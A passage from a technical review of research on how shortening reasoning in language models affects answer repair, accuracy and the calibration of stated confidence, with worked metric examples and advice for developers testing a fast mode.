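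Taking both answers from one trace avoids the noise of comparing separate runs. If two modes each get a problem right half the time, comparing one run from each will appear to show a repaired answer a quarter of the time and a spoiled one another quarter, by chance alone. Sun and colleagues found that tasks solved at lower effort failed at higher effort about as often as chance would predict.

However, the count leaves out mistakes that the model fixes before it gives a complete answer. If the model in the hall example had noticed that 18 × 4 is 72 before it subtracted the broken seats, no wrong answer would have appeared, and the problem would have counted as right then right. An empty thinking block or skip mode can remove that kind of correction too. To measure the loss, a developer has to run both modes several times on each problem and compare how often each gives the right answer.

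### Most checking confirms the first answer

Kang and colleagues applied their method to eight reasoning models, with 7 billion to 685 billion parameters, on five sets of maths problems. Between 17% and 48% of the tokens came after the first answer. More than 90% of the passages between one answer and the next left the answer unchanged, and in most cases fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. The reasoning after the first answer raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points, so the invented model, which gains seven, overstates the benefit of reflection.

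The 2% is a share of all reflections, including the many that follow a right answer and have nothing to correct. Min and colleagues found that full reasoning would have corrected 42% of the wrong answers at which a confidence threshold stopped the model. The two figures are compatible because Min and colleagues counted only wrong answers, and they prompted the model for those answers midway through its reasoning, often before it had offered one. A model may rarely revise an answer it gives unprompted and still improve on one it was prompted to give too early.

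Kang and colleagues then tried stopping Qwen3-8B at its first answer, using a small model to detect it. This saved 29.9% of the tokens and lowered average accuracy from 84.7% to 80.9%. This loss is slightly larger than the gain any of the eight models got from reflection, so the detector probably stopped some traces too soon. On the easiest set, accuracy fell from 97.4% to 94.4%, which means the share of wrong answers more than doubled, from 2.6% to 5.6%.

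They also trained a second small model to read each question and predict whether reflection would help. If it predicted that reflection would help, the system waited for the third answer before stopping. The average loss shrank to 2.9 points, and the saving fell to 24.5%.

Reasoning from the start doesn't guarantee an independent answer either. *Not All Test-Time Compute Is Evidence* (2026) compared a model's direct answers with its answers after a full chain of thought. When the direct answer was wrong, the model often gave the same wrong answer after the long reasoning.

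In *FoE*, Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2026) make the stronger claim that a model's first solution is usually its best and later ones tend to do harm. The title is short for "Forest of Errors", because one uncorrected mistake leads to others, which branch out like a tree. They excluded problems where every solution was correct. Among the rest, Qwen3-32B's later solutions on AIME 2025 turned a right answer into a wrong one in 13.0% of cases and a wrong one into a right one in 7.1%. For DeepSeek's 70B model on graduate-level science questions, the figures were 21.2% and 0.9%.

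These figures don't fit well with the results of dropping the later solutions. The 70B model answered 64.5% of the science questions correctly. If the percentages describe its final answers, it changed a correct answer to a wrong one on about 7.6% of all questions and corrected a wrong one on 0.3%, so dropping the later solutions should have raised accuracy by about seven points. But when Jiang and colleagues added only their method for dropping them, accuracy rose by 0.2 points.

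Across seven models and five tests, accuracy stayed within 0.2 points of full reasoning while token use fell by 30% to 64%. The AIME results need some caution because three runs of 30 problems can change accuracy only in steps of 1.1 points, yet many of the reported changes are 0.1 or 0.2. Overall, the results are good evidence that the later solutions were unnecessary on average, but weak evidence that they did harm.

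The method also has a stricter stopping rule than accepting the first answer. At every second step, it requests a trial answer using four differently worded prompts and samples 12 answers to each. It stops only if at least 60% of the answers to each prompt agree and all four prompts produce the same answer. In a test of the full system, which also steers the first solution away from likely errors, lowering the agreement threshold from 60% to 50% cut Qwen3-32B's accuracy on 500 competition problems from 97.9% to 87.4%.

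Jiang and colleagues also tested whether reflection fixes errors that are pointed out to the model, by inserting messages into Qwen3-8B's reasoning that flagged an early mistake. The model properly corrected the mistake 67.1% of the time during its first solution, but less than 5% of the time during later ones. Otherwise, it usually changed the wording and kept the same faulty logic. A mistake therefore seems much easier to fix before the model has built a whole solution on it.

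### What the checks consist of

The content of the checks may explain why so few change anything. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) sorted 277,534 steps of mathematical reasoning into 17 kinds. People labelled 9,841 of the steps, and a language model labelled the rest. Most of the reflection was simple monitoring, in which the model looks over its work for errors. The models rarely worked out why an attempt had failed or changed their strategy as a result.

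The checks after an initial answer were especially weak. In these checks, DeepSeek-R1 fixed five wrong answers, all by correcting the formatting. Alibaba's QwQ fixed none and changed three right answers to wrong ones. The newer MiniMax-M2 monitored itself more effectively, so counts from older models may not apply to current ones.

In *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026) studied which behaviours accompany correct answers. They collected 15,282 traces from 15 models of 3B to 9B parameters on three text-only tests and three with images, then used GPT-4o to label the behaviours in each trace. Self-correction appeared in roughly 21% to 55% of the reasoning models' traces and 3% to 15% of the ordinary models'.

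A behaviour's "lift" is accuracy in traces that contain it minus accuracy in traces that don't. In the text-only models, lift was 12.4 points for self-correction, 1.0 for considering alternatives and −13.9 for expressing uncertainty. Confidence that matched the strength of the reasoning had a lift of 79.6 points, but that figure is probably inflated. GPT-4o had access to the right answer when it labelled the traces, which would make confidence in a wrong answer look less justified.

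Training for long reasoning therefore adds a lot of visible self-correction, which is only a modest sign of a right answer. That doesn't mean a developer can remove it with little loss of accuracy. A model usually corrects itself because something has gone wrong, so the lift compares many traces that contained a mistake with many that didn't.

### When reflection repairs answers

Among traces with at least one detected failure, Nyandwi and colleagues found that those with self-correction were right 39 percentage points more often than those without. To control for problem difficulty, they also generated eight traces for each of 250 competition problems with Qwen3-4B and compared traces on the same problem. For the reasoning version, traces with self-correction were right 27 percentage points more often. Neither comparison proves that the correction caused the right answer, because a trace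 with self-correction may have been closer to a solution anyway.

The benefit also depends on the task. On 350 competition maths problems, reasoning models reached the right answer in 40.8% of traces with a detected failure, compared with 17.8% for ordinary models. On LogiQA2, a test of logical reasoning, reasoning models did so in only 11.1% of such traces, compared with 24.5% for ordinary models, which also scored higher overall, often by taking shortcuts that worked. In a family of models that read images, the gain from self-correction fell from 30.0 points at 2B parameters to 5.9 at 32B, so larger models may depend on it less.

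Chen and colleagues tested whether better reflection could correct errors that ordinary checking had not. They took 62 cases in which DeepSeek-R1 or QwQ had given a wrong answer and not corrected it, and cut each trace just after that answer. They then prompted the model, with instructions and examples, to find the cause of the failure, consider what it could have done differently and adjust its approach. The model reached the right answer in 43 cases (69%).

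This shows that the models could fix many of the errors, but not that the same prompt would raise accuracy in use. All 62 answers were known to be wrong, whereas an operator would have to use the prompt on right answers too, and some of those might become wrong. The models might also have fixed some of the 62 on a second attempt without the prompt.

Zeng, Yang and Wang (2025), in *Reflective Confidence*, compared guided reflection with a plain restart, and their method doesn't need to know which traces are wrong. It extends DeepConf, which generates many traces for each problem, abandons those whose confidence falls too low and takes a vote among the rest. For each problem, the system sets a confidence threshold from 16 initial traces, then monitors 16 more. When confidence in one of these drops below the threshold, Reflective Confidence keeps the trace and prompts the model to review its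 reasoning so far, identify the flaw and continue.

They tested three responses to low confidence with Qwen3-8B on AIME 2025:

| Response to low confidence | Accuracy | Interrupted traces that ended right | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abandon the trace | 73.3% | None | 15.6 million |
| Go back one sentence and try again | 76.7% | 35.4% | 16.5 million |
| Reflect, then continue | 83.3% | 65.8% | 18.0 million |

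The gain over abandoning traces is ten points, but on 30 problems that means 25 solved instead of 22, and it takes 15% more tokens. The difference in rescued traces is more convincing. A restart rescued about a third of the low-confidence traces and reflection rescued about two thirds, so a second try alone could explain roughly half of reflection's rescues, but not the rest.

This seems to conflict with MetaCtrl, where adding an action that prompted the model to check its work lowered accuracy. The timing may explain the difference, because Zeng and colleagues interrupted a trace only after an unusual drop in confidence. A vote among many traces also limited the damage from any one bad revision. Like other confidence-based methods, theirs misses mistakes the model makes with high confidence.

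### What shortening removes

The word ban in *Skywork-R1V3 Technical Report*, a method called NoWait, is a crude way to cut reflection. The banned words include "Wait", "Alternatively" and "Hmm". The test was a set of 900 questions with images, from many academic subjects:

| Mode | Average tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | 1,272 | 76.0% |
| NoWait | 1,040 | 74.1% |
| No thinking | 263 | 68.9% |

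NoWait used 18% fewer tokens, and the model answered about 17 fewer questions correctly. Removing the rest of the reasoning saved another 777 tokens and lowered accuracy by a further 5.2 points. Per 100 tokens saved, accuracy fell by about 0.8 points with NoWait and 0.7 points when the rest was removed. The text that NoWait removed therefore contributed at least as much to accuracy per token as the remaining reasoning, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that deliberation is mostly padding. The figures can't show how many answers changed in each direction, or whether the model still did some of its checking using different words.

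A hard limit on length lowered the score more. At 1,024 tokens, the same model scored 61.6%, lower than with no thinking.

Training can shorten reasoning more selectively. *ConPress* (Deng, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a model reasons more briefly when a prompt contains several questions. Even adding "1+1=?" after a maths problem cut the reasoning on that problem by more than 40% in two models. Using this effect directly is risky, because putting three test problems in one prompt lowered a DeepSeek 7B model's accuracy on competition problems from 91.6% to 60.8%.

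Instead, they collected short solutions by putting three questions in each prompt, and kept the shortest correct solution to each question. They then trained the model on about 8,000 of these solutions, one question at a time. After training, the 7B model used 34% fewer tokens across five maths tests, and its average accuracy didn't change. A 4B Qwen model used 49% fewer tokens, and its average accuracy fell by 0.6 points.

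Deng and colleagues also measured where the 7B model's reasoning had become shorter, by counting tokens before and after the first right answer:

| Test | Before the first right answer | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Grade-school problems | 496 → 266 (−46%) | 374 → 178 (−52%) |
| 500 competition problems | 1,681 → 1,038 (−38%) | 1,320 → 365 (−72%) |
| AMC competition | 2,812 → 2,074 (−26%) | 1,323 → 455 (−66%) |
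| AIME 2025 | 7,791 → 5,480 (−30%) | 771 → 609 (−21%) |

On three of the four tests, the training shortened the checking after the solution more than the solving itself. The exception was AIME 2025, where the model wrote little after a right answer even before training, and most of the reduction came from the search for a solution. Words associated with exploring and verifying also became rarer relative to the length of the text, while planning words stayed about as common.

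The model has no answer key, so it may learn to stop soon after wrong answers as well as right ones. The choice of training examples makes this more likely, because training used only the shortest correct solution for each question, and a solution that makes and corrects a mistake will usually be longer than one that was right from the start. The last column looks reassuring because cutting text after a right answer can't lose a correction of that answer, but it doesn't rule out lost corrections of wrong answers. Stable average accuracy doesn't rule them out either, since better first answers could make up for them.

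### Which reflection is safe to cut

The safest text to cut is repeated confirmation of an answer that has already passed a strict test of agreement, if the model rarely corrects its first answers on that kind of problem. *Efficient Reasoning Through Suppression of Self-Affirmation Reflections in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) suggests a way to recognise such passages. It used a language model to identify reflections that merely affirmed earlier steps, and found that the reasoning model tended to assign a lower probability to the first word of these than of other reflections. A controller could check for this lower probability, but the method would need testing on reflections that correct a wrong answer.

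Reflection before the first complete answer is riskier to remove, because Jiang and colleagues found most of the genuine corrections there. Checks that follow a contradiction or a sharp drop in confidence are also worth keeping. Banning the word "Wait" or setting a fixed token limit cuts reflection without separating these useful kinds from routine confirmation.

Removing reflection from training data is a separate decision from stopping a trained model's reasoning early. Kang and colleagues trained ordinary 7B and 8B models on reasoning traces cut at each answer from the first to the sixth, keeping the total number of training tokens the same. Models trained on traces cut at the sixth answer scored about four points higher than those trained on traces cut at the first. Nearly all of that gain came from solving more problems on the first attempt, and the extra reflection in training hardly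 improved the models' ability to correct themselves.

To decide on a cut, a developer can take problems with known answers from the system's own workload, run them in slow mode and make the four-way count for each kind of task. Reading the wrong-then-right traces can show whether the model fixed a real error or only the formatting. The developer should then apply the cut and run the same problems again, ideally several times, because training can change the first answers as well as the checks. If the provider hides the chain of thought, the developer can only compare repeated runs at different effort levels, which give average rates rather than individual repairs.

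With this count, a developer can also work out what reflection costs per added right answer. Suppose the text after the first answer averages 1,500 tokens in the 1,000-problem example, at $10 per million tokens. That text costs $15 in total and adds 70 right answers, or about 21 cents for each. Cutting it saves money overall only if a wrong answer costs less than 21 cents. This calculation assumes that all errors cost the same, so a developer whose 90 repaired answers include drug doses or legal deadlines should weigh those answers separately.

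Small samples can make a cut in reasoning look safer than it is. If a developer checks 300 problems and finds no repairs, the true repair rate could still be about 1%, and the cut would then leave about ten errors uncorrected in every 1,000 answers.

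## Measuring whether shorter reasoning makes a model overconfident

In the 1,000-problem example, stopping at the first answer cut accuracy from 77% to 70%. People can notice this drop only if the model's confidence falls too.

A model's confidence can be measured in two ways. Stated confidence is what the model writes when asked how sure it is. Token-probability confidence, which most early-exit methods use, is calculated from the probabilities of the tokens in the answer. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* that reasoning distorts token-probability confidence. Once a chain of thought contains "therefore the answer should be C", the token C is almost certain to follow, whether or not it is correct. Most research on confidence in reasoning models therefore relies on stated confidence, which is also the only kind available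 from many closed models.

### Calibration error, Brier score and AUROC

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the usual measure. The tester sorts answers into groups by confidence, for example all those between 80% and 90%, and finds the gap in each group between average confidence and the share of right answers. ECE is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers in each group:

ECE = Σ (n_m / N) × |accuracy_m − confidence_m|

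Here n_m is the number of answers in group m and N is the total. A perfectly calibrated model scores 0. ECE doesn't show whether confidence is too high or too low, so Michael and colleagues also report overconfidence, which is average confidence minus accuracy.

The Brier score is the average of (c − y)² over individual answers, where c is the confidence and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better.

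AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) depends only on the order of the confidence values, not their size. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 means that every right answer ranks above every wrong one.

Suppose two models each answer seven of ten questions correctly. Model A's stated confidence is always 95%, while Model B's is 85% when it is right and 55% when it is wrong.

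| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Overconfidence | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| ECE | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| Brier score | 0.27 | 0.11 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 1.0 |

All of Model A's answers fall in one group, with a gap of 0.95 − 0.70 = 0.25. Model B's answers fall into two groups: seven at 85% confidence, all right, with a gap of 0.15, and three at 55%, all wrong, with a gap of 0.55. Model B's average gap, weighted by group size, is 0.7 × 0.15 + 0.3 × 0.55 = 0.27.

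Model B has a slightly worse ECE but is far more useful, because a controller that retried every answer below 70% confidence would catch all three of its errors. No threshold would do that for Model A. A model that was right 70% of the time and gave every answer 70% confidence would have an ECE of 0, but its confidence wouldn't help a controller choose which answers to retry. AUROC therefore matters most when a controller compares confidence with a threshold, and ECE when a person reads the confidence as the probability that an answer is correct.

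### Reasoning models and their ordinary counterparts

*Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) provides the largest body of evidence that slow reasoning improves calibration. It compared six reasoning models with ordinary versions of the same four 32B models, on 1,000 questions from each of six datasets. Two datasets, TriviaQA and NonambigQA, contain factual questions. The other four are the maths and non-maths parts of two hard multiple-choice exams. Each model had to work out an answer, assess its confidence step by step, and pick one of ten labels from "Almost no chance" (0–10%) to "Almost certain" (90–100%).

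Yoon and colleagues report that the reasoning models were better calibrated in 33 of the 36 comparisons. On the exams, they seem to have counted only the Brier score and AUROC. Including ECE lowers the count to 32, because DeepSeek's 32B model did slightly worse than its counterpart on one maths set (0.105 against 0.094). The published results for two of the reasoning models, QwQ and Qwen3 with thinking on, are identical to three decimals on all six datasets, which looks like a copying error. Without those two models, the count is 21 of 24, so the overall finding still holds.

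Higher accuracy can't explain all of the improvement in calibration. On TriviaQA, the DeepSeek model got 72.7% of questions right and the ordinary Qwen2.5 model got 71.8%, but their calibration errors were 0.042 and 0.129. The ordinary model put more than 80% of its answers in the top two confidence groups. The DeepSeek model used a wider range of confidence levels, though it rarely went below 55% confidence.

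The best comparison for someone building a switch is one model tested in both modes, which Qwen3 allows. Qwen3's main results are suspect, but Yoon and colleagues also ran a version in which models gave only a verbal confidence label, without a number. In that version, Qwen3's calibration error on TriviaQA rose from 0.079 with thinking on to 0.169 with it off, while its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 71.7%.

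The result depends somewhat on how the models are asked for their confidence. Calibration generally got worse when they wrote a plain probability instead of choosing a label. In that format, three of the four reasoning models tested on NonambigQA had calibration errors at least as high as their non-reasoning counterparts'. The reasoning models still had higher AUROC in every comparison, meaning their confidence better separated correct answers from incorrect ones, even where it was no better calibrated.

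Michael and colleagues found a similar result in a preregistered study of 11 models. On average, the models stated 88% confidence but got 79% right. They were most overconfident on hard tests and underconfident on easy ones. Psychologists have long seen this pattern in people and call it the hard-easy effect.

Michael and colleagues built a test called LifeEval to vary difficulty without changing the task. Each prompt gives the model a person's sex and an age they have already reached. The model guesses the age at which the person will die and states the chance that the guess is correct to within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. US life tables give the true chance. On average, the models stated a 34.2% chance for the one-year margin, when the true figure was 9.6%, and an 80.5% chance for the 20-year margin, when the true figure was 92.0%.

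The five reasoning models had an average ECE of 0.037 on this test, compared with 0.150 for the six ordinary models, although the two groups' guesses were about equally good. The gap somewhat overstates the benefit of reasoning, because the ordinary group included small and older models such as Llama 3.1 8B and Claude Haiku 3.

The hard-easy effect complicates any test of a fast mode. Overconfidence is confidence minus accuracy, so it grows if fast mode gets more answers wrong and confidence barely changes. It would also grow if cutting the reasoning raised the model's confidence. Telling these faults apart requires looking at accuracy and confidence separately.

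### Cutting out exploration and backtracking

Yoon and colleagues' most informative experiment changed the reasoning and watched what happened to confidence. They took the DeepSeek 32B model's own chains of thought on the two factual datasets, removed one component at a time, and had the model answer again from what was left. In one version, GPT-4.1 cut every alternative, revision and backtrack, leaving a straight path to the answer. In another, it removed or reworded only hedging phrases such as "I think" and "maybe". A third left out the passage in which the model assessed its own confidence. The results on TriviaQA were:

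| Reasoning before the answer | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 72.7% | 0.042 | 0.157 | 0.782 |
| Without the confidence assessment | 72.2% | 0.063 | 0.166 | 0.763 |
| Without hedging | 72.6% | 0.109 | 0.154 | 0.837 |
| Without exploration and backtracking | 73.1% | 0.161 | 0.179 | 0.734 |
| None | 69.7% | 0.150 | 0.206 | 0.689 |

Cutting exploration and backtracking left accuracy almost unchanged, but calibration error nearly quadrupled, to about the level with no reasoning. If all of the calibration error was overconfidence, average stated confidence rose from about 77% to 89%. Results on NonambigQA were similar, as accuracy went from 49.1% to 50.0% and calibration error rose from 0.195 to 0.341.

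The last row is directly relevant to fast mode. Removing all the reasoning lowered accuracy by three points, while average confidence, on the same assumption, rose from about 77% to 85%. This is worse than if confidence had stayed the same.

The effect on the other two measures, Brier score and AUROC, was less dramatic. Without exploration and backtracking, both scores on TriviaQA were about halfway between those for complete reasoning and no reasoning, so the remaining reasoning still helped the model tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

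Removing the hedging made the model resemble Model B. It almost always gave its confidence as either 95% or 65%, and its 95% answers were mostly right while its 65% answers were mostly wrong. Its calibration error more than doubled, but its AUROC improved. A controller could make good use of these confidence levels, but a customer who took them literally would be misled.

The experiment supports limited conclusions. The edit kept only the parts of the reasoning that supported the final answer, so the model judged its confidence from a one-sided argument. A model that reasons briefly without being edited may not argue so one-sidedly. The edits also overlap. In Yoon and colleagues' published example, the model works out that the Order of the Elephant is Danish, and cutting its consideration of Sweden and Norway also removed every expression of doubt. The edited text was much shorter too. Some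 of the increase in calibration error may therefore come from the lost hedging or the shorter length.

The experiment used a model from 2025 and factual questions, where reasoning changes few answers. On a maths problem, shortening the reasoning in the same way could remove a correction and so change accuracy too. The experiment can't show how confidence would change in that case.

Yoon and colleagues also ran the experiment in reverse by giving three ordinary models a prompt containing three examples of slow thinking on other questions. All three models improved on every calibration measure on both datasets. GLM-4's calibration error on TriviaQA fell from 0.150 to 0.029, and Qwen2.5's fell from 0.135 to 0.091 with no change in accuracy. Together, the two experiments support a causal link much more strongly than the comparison between models does, because removing slow thinking raised the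 error and adding it lowered the error.

### When more effort doesn't help

Other researchers have found that longer reasoning makes overconfidence worse. In *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025) used statements from United Nations climate reports, in which scientists label each finding with low, medium, high or very high confidence. The researchers hid the labels and asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to guess them, giving it reasoning budgets from 0 to 24,576 tokens.

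The model overestimated the scientists' confidence in the climate statements by 6% with no reasoning and by 21.3% with 384 tokens of reasoning. On a second task, guessing how firmly an international agency classes substances as causing cancer, the overestimate rose from 15.6% to 35.6% at 320 tokens. Accuracy on the climate statements rose from 41.7% to a peak of 45.0% with a small budget, fell to about 35.7% at 768 tokens, and returned to 41.7% with the largest budget.

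These results are a warning about longer reasoning, but they concern a different kind of confidence. The study had the model estimate how sure the scientists were, without asking for its confidence in that estimate. The model could have labelled a statement "high" while giving that label only a 40% chance of being right. In this report's terms, Lacombe and colleagues measured a bias in the answers, so their finding doesn't contradict Yoon and colleagues' as directly as the two titles suggest.

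In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026) asked eleven models to state their uncertainty on 400 questions, such as what percentage of people in Germany are extremely conscientious. The models gave each estimate with a 95% interval, a range that should contain the true value 95% of the time. The intervals contained it only 9% to 44% of the time, depending on the model and effort level.

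Raising the effort from low to high made the intervals wider, but the change in how often they contained the truth was not statistically significant (p = 0.25). The choice of model mattered far more. Claude Opus 4.5's intervals contained the truth 42.6% of the time, compared with 9.5% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

Missing answers make effort levels harder to compare. At low effort, DeepSeek's reasoning model gave no usable answer to 88.8% of the questions because it used up its whole budget before answering. Gemini 3 Pro gave no usable answer to 21.5% at low effort, and the questions it did answer tended to be easier. Low-effort results may therefore look better than they would if every question had been answered.

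In *QuantSightBench*, Qin and Andriushchenko (2026) found that effort generally helped. Their 1,000 questions ask for quantities in the news, such as the size of the 2025 silver shortage, and the models didn't yet know the outcomes. The target was a 90% interval. No model reached it, and the best, Gemini 3.1 Pro with a news search tool, managed 79.1%. In a separate test with background information but no search, the share of intervals containing the truth varied with effort as follows:

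| Model | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 77.1% | 78.4% | 76.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 65.4% | 69.7% | 72.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 69.9% | 71.4% | 72.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 63.1% | Not available | 65.0% |

Opus 4.5's gain of seven points is substantial, but the gains of two or three points for Sonnet and Gemini could be chance. A model can always raise its coverage by giving uselessly wide intervals, so Qin and Andriushchenko also used a score that penalizes both width and misses. This score improved from low to high effort for the two Claude models and Gemini and hardly changed for GPT-5.1, so the Claude models' extra coverage didn't come only from wider intervals.

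Qin and Andriushchenko also show that length can mislead. With the search tool, models' intervals contained the truth about 86% of the time when they made one round of searches and 65% when they made five, probably because they searched more on harder questions. Comparing long and short chains of thought from the same setting can mislead in the same way, so a test should change the setting and keep the questions fixed.

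Hiremath and Hiremath (2026) argue in *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* that a little reasoning improves calibration but more makes it worse, because the model commits to a first guess and writes each further sentence to agree with it. The mechanism is plausible, but their evidence is weak. They tested Llama 3.1 8B on 47 trick questions, and its calibration error fell from 0.104 with a light reasoning budget to 0.050 with a medium one and 0.015 with a heavy one, so the longest reasoning gave the best calibration of the three.

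Their numbers are also inconsistent. They report that average confidence exceeded accuracy by more than 0.25 at every budget. ECE can't be smaller than that difference, because gaps in opposite directions don't cancel out in it. An ECE of 0.015 is therefore impossible if both figures describe the same answers.

### What stated confidence tracks

All these measures treat stated confidence as an estimate of the chance of being right. Dharshan Kumaran of Google DeepMind doubts that stated confidence is mainly such an estimate. In the experiments in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026), a model first answered a question and stated its confidence. In a separate step, it saw its answer again, along with any reasoning, and decided whether to give the answer to a user or say "I don't know".

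Stated confidence predicted that decision better than it predicted whether the answer was right. Across 46 combinations of model, test and prompt, its AUROC averaged 0.16 higher for the decision than for correctness. The pattern held in 15 of 16 cases with reasoning models, and the difference was no smaller for them than for ordinary models.

This could happen simply because the model withholds every answer below some level of confidence. Its confidence would then predict the decision very well, even if it were a genuine but rough estimate of being right. To test this, Kumaran used ordinary models, whose token probabilities are a fairly good guide to correctness, and removed from their stated confidence everything the token probabilities could account for. If the remainder were only noise, it should have predicted nothing. For confidence given as a label, it still predicted the decision (median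 AUROC 0.64) but not correctness (0.49).

Kumaran also examined the hidden states of Google's Gemma 4 just after it had answered, before any mention of withholding. A simple classifier on these states had an AUROC of 0.94 for predicting whether the model would later withhold its answer, but only 0.66 for predicting whether the answer was correct. Shifting the states along a direction tied to stated confidence changed how often the model withheld its answer.

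Stated confidence still carries some information about correctness. But it may rise because the model has become more likely to endorse an answer, without better grounds for it. That would fit Yoon and colleagues' experiment, since a chain of thought with the alternatives removed contains nothing that counts against the answer. This is also a problem for escalation, because a controller that retries answers with low stated confidence will tend to retry those the model wouldn't endorse anyway and miss wrong answers that it would endorse.

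The text surrounding a model's reasoning can also change its stated confidence. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) studies how additional context in a prompt shortens a model's reasoning. When the same partial chain of thought appeared with and without such context, the model's stated confidence was higher on average with the context. A difference in confidence between two modes may therefore come partly from their prompts.

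Customers often see no confidence figure and judge an answer by its tone. Ziabari, Ghazizadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning on a Spectrum*, studied how fast and slow styles affect that tone. They wrote 2,000 questions, each with an intuitive "System 1" answer and a deliberate "System 2" answer, and adjusted the answers to nearly the same average length (82 and 84 tokens). They then trained versions of Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B to prefer one style or the other.

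The Llama models trained on System 2 answers used more hedging words, such as "might" and "possibly", on arithmetic and commonsense questions, and gave their tokens lower probabilities. The models trained on System 1 answers gave a definite answer more often, but only on commonsense questions.

Hedging wasn't a reliable sign of error. System 2 training increased hedging on both arithmetic and commonsense questions. Accuracy generally improved on arithmetic but was equal or lower on commonsense questions. With one training method, Llama scored 60.9% on one commonsense test after System 2 training and 68.2% after System 1 training. Ziabari and colleagues didn't measure calibration, so we can't tell from their results whether either version was overconfident.

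The difference in tone may also come directly from the training answers. One System 1 example answers a question about a job interview with "Yes, I excel in interviews", while its System 2 counterpart recommends preparation. A model trained on such pairs could learn to sound sure or cautious without any change in its estimate of whether its answers are correct. Nyandwi and colleagues similarly found that training for long reasoning makes models express more doubt.

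### Kind of reasoning or amount

Yoon and colleagues suggest that the kind of reasoning matters more than the amount. When they added "Wait" to the end of finished chains of thought to make the models continue for further rounds, the Brier score did not reliably improve. Removing exploration and backtracking, however, was harmful.

*When Confidence Rises Too Early* (2026) also offers some support. It tracks confidence through the chain of thought in faithful reasoning and in shortcut reasoning, where the model doesn't get its answer from the steps it writes. Confidence tended to start high in shortcut reasoning and to build gradually in faithful reasoning. This difference identified shortcuts with an AUROC of 0.947 in one setting, but no method of estimating confidence worked well in every setting.

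Problems with several right answers give more mixed evidence. In *Beware of Reasoning Overconfidence*, Guan, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models to list every valid class timetable under a set of constraints, or every subset of some numbers that adds up to a target. Models using short reasoning typically found a few solutions and were very confident they had found them all. As the problems got harder, they found a smaller share but stayed just as confident. Models using long reasoning found more solutions and became less confident on harder problems, though they were still far from well calibrated. Even in slow mode, Qwen3-8B found only 10% of the valid timetables.

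Guan and colleagues interrupted the long reasoning after different numbers of reflection rounds and found more solutions with lower confidence when they interrupted later. This fits the idea that reflection is what helps. But each round also adds text, and they found that longer chains generally had lower confidence, so their results can't separate the effect of reflection from that of length.

The kind of reasoning may also explain why effort did little in some studies. Claude Opus 4.5 appears in both of the interval studies, and extra effort clearly improved its intervals only in Qin and Andriushchenko's. Their questions came with background information for a model to weigh. Hobor and colleagues asked for obscure statistics without any background information, and a model that doesn't know a figure can't find it by considering alternatives. Lacombe and colleagues' models faced a similar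 problem, since the label on a climate statement depends on evidence that the statement doesn't contain.

However, these three studies varied a budget or an effort setting and didn't examine what the models wrote, so their results are consistent with the explanation but don't test it. A proper test would compare chains of thought of equal length, some that explore alternatives and some that only elaborate on the first idea, and measure the calibration of each. Ziabari and colleagues came closest by matching the length of their training answers, but they measured hedging rather than calibration.

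The evidence so far best supports the claim that removing exploration and backtracking can make a model more confident without making it more accurate. It doesn't support the broader claim that a higher effort setting makes confidence more trustworthy.

### Testing and correcting a fast mode's confidence

A developer can measure the effect on a particular system by running the same problems in both modes and recording accuracy, average confidence, ECE, the Brier score and AUROC for each. The request for confidence should be the same in both modes and ask only for a number or a label. Yoon and colleagues told models to assess their confidence step by step, which suited their purpose but would bring reasoning back into a fast mode.

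Expected calibration error (ECE) needs a fairly large sample. Suppose a model is perfectly calibrated at 80% confidence, but the tester has only ten answers at that confidence level. The share of correct answers will differ from 80% by about ten points on average, so the model will seem to have a calibration error of about 0.10. With 100 answers, the average difference is about three points. Several of the differences between models are no bigger than ten points, so small tests can easily produce or hide them.

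The confidence figures are most useful alongside the four-way count. In the 1,000-problem example, stopping early leaves 90 wrong answers that full reasoning would have corrected. If 75 of them have a stated confidence below 80%, a controller that retries everything below that level will correct those 75. If only 15 do, the other 75 will reach people as confident wrong answers. The average calibration error could be similar in both cases.

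Some overconfidence is easy to correct afterwards. If answers that fast mode labels "95%" are right 80% of the time on problems with known answers, the software can display 80% instead. This lowers ECE but doesn't change AUROC, because the answers stay in the same order when ranked by confidence. If fast mode labeled every answer 95%, the correction would change every label to 80%, and a controller still couldn't use the labels to choose which answers to retry.

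Hobor and colleagues made a similar correction to their intervals with a method called conformal prediction. On a set of questions with known answers, they divided each estimate's error by the width of its interval. They then chose a multiplier, q, large enough to cover about 95% of those errors, and replaced each new interval with

estimate ± q × original width

This brought coverage close to 95% in most cases. The multiplier, q, was typically between 2 and 5, which Hobor and colleagues describe as widening the intervals two to five times. But their formula makes the new interval 2q times as wide as the old one, so it is four to ten times as wide. With q = 2, an interval from 20% to 30% around an estimate of 25% becomes 5% to 45%, which may reflect the real uncertainty but is far less useful.

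Training can address the problem earlier. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) argues that models start out stating confidence within a narrow range, so reinforcement learning never tries enough other values to find better ones. Its remedy, CalibSFT, first trains the model on confidence targets derived from its own sampled answers, without training it to imitate the wrong ones. Across 16 benchmarks, this improved calibration and also made confidence better at separating right answers from wrong ones, which relabelling can't do. A developer who trains a model to reason more briefly could add this step, but would still have to measure confidence again in the shortened mode.

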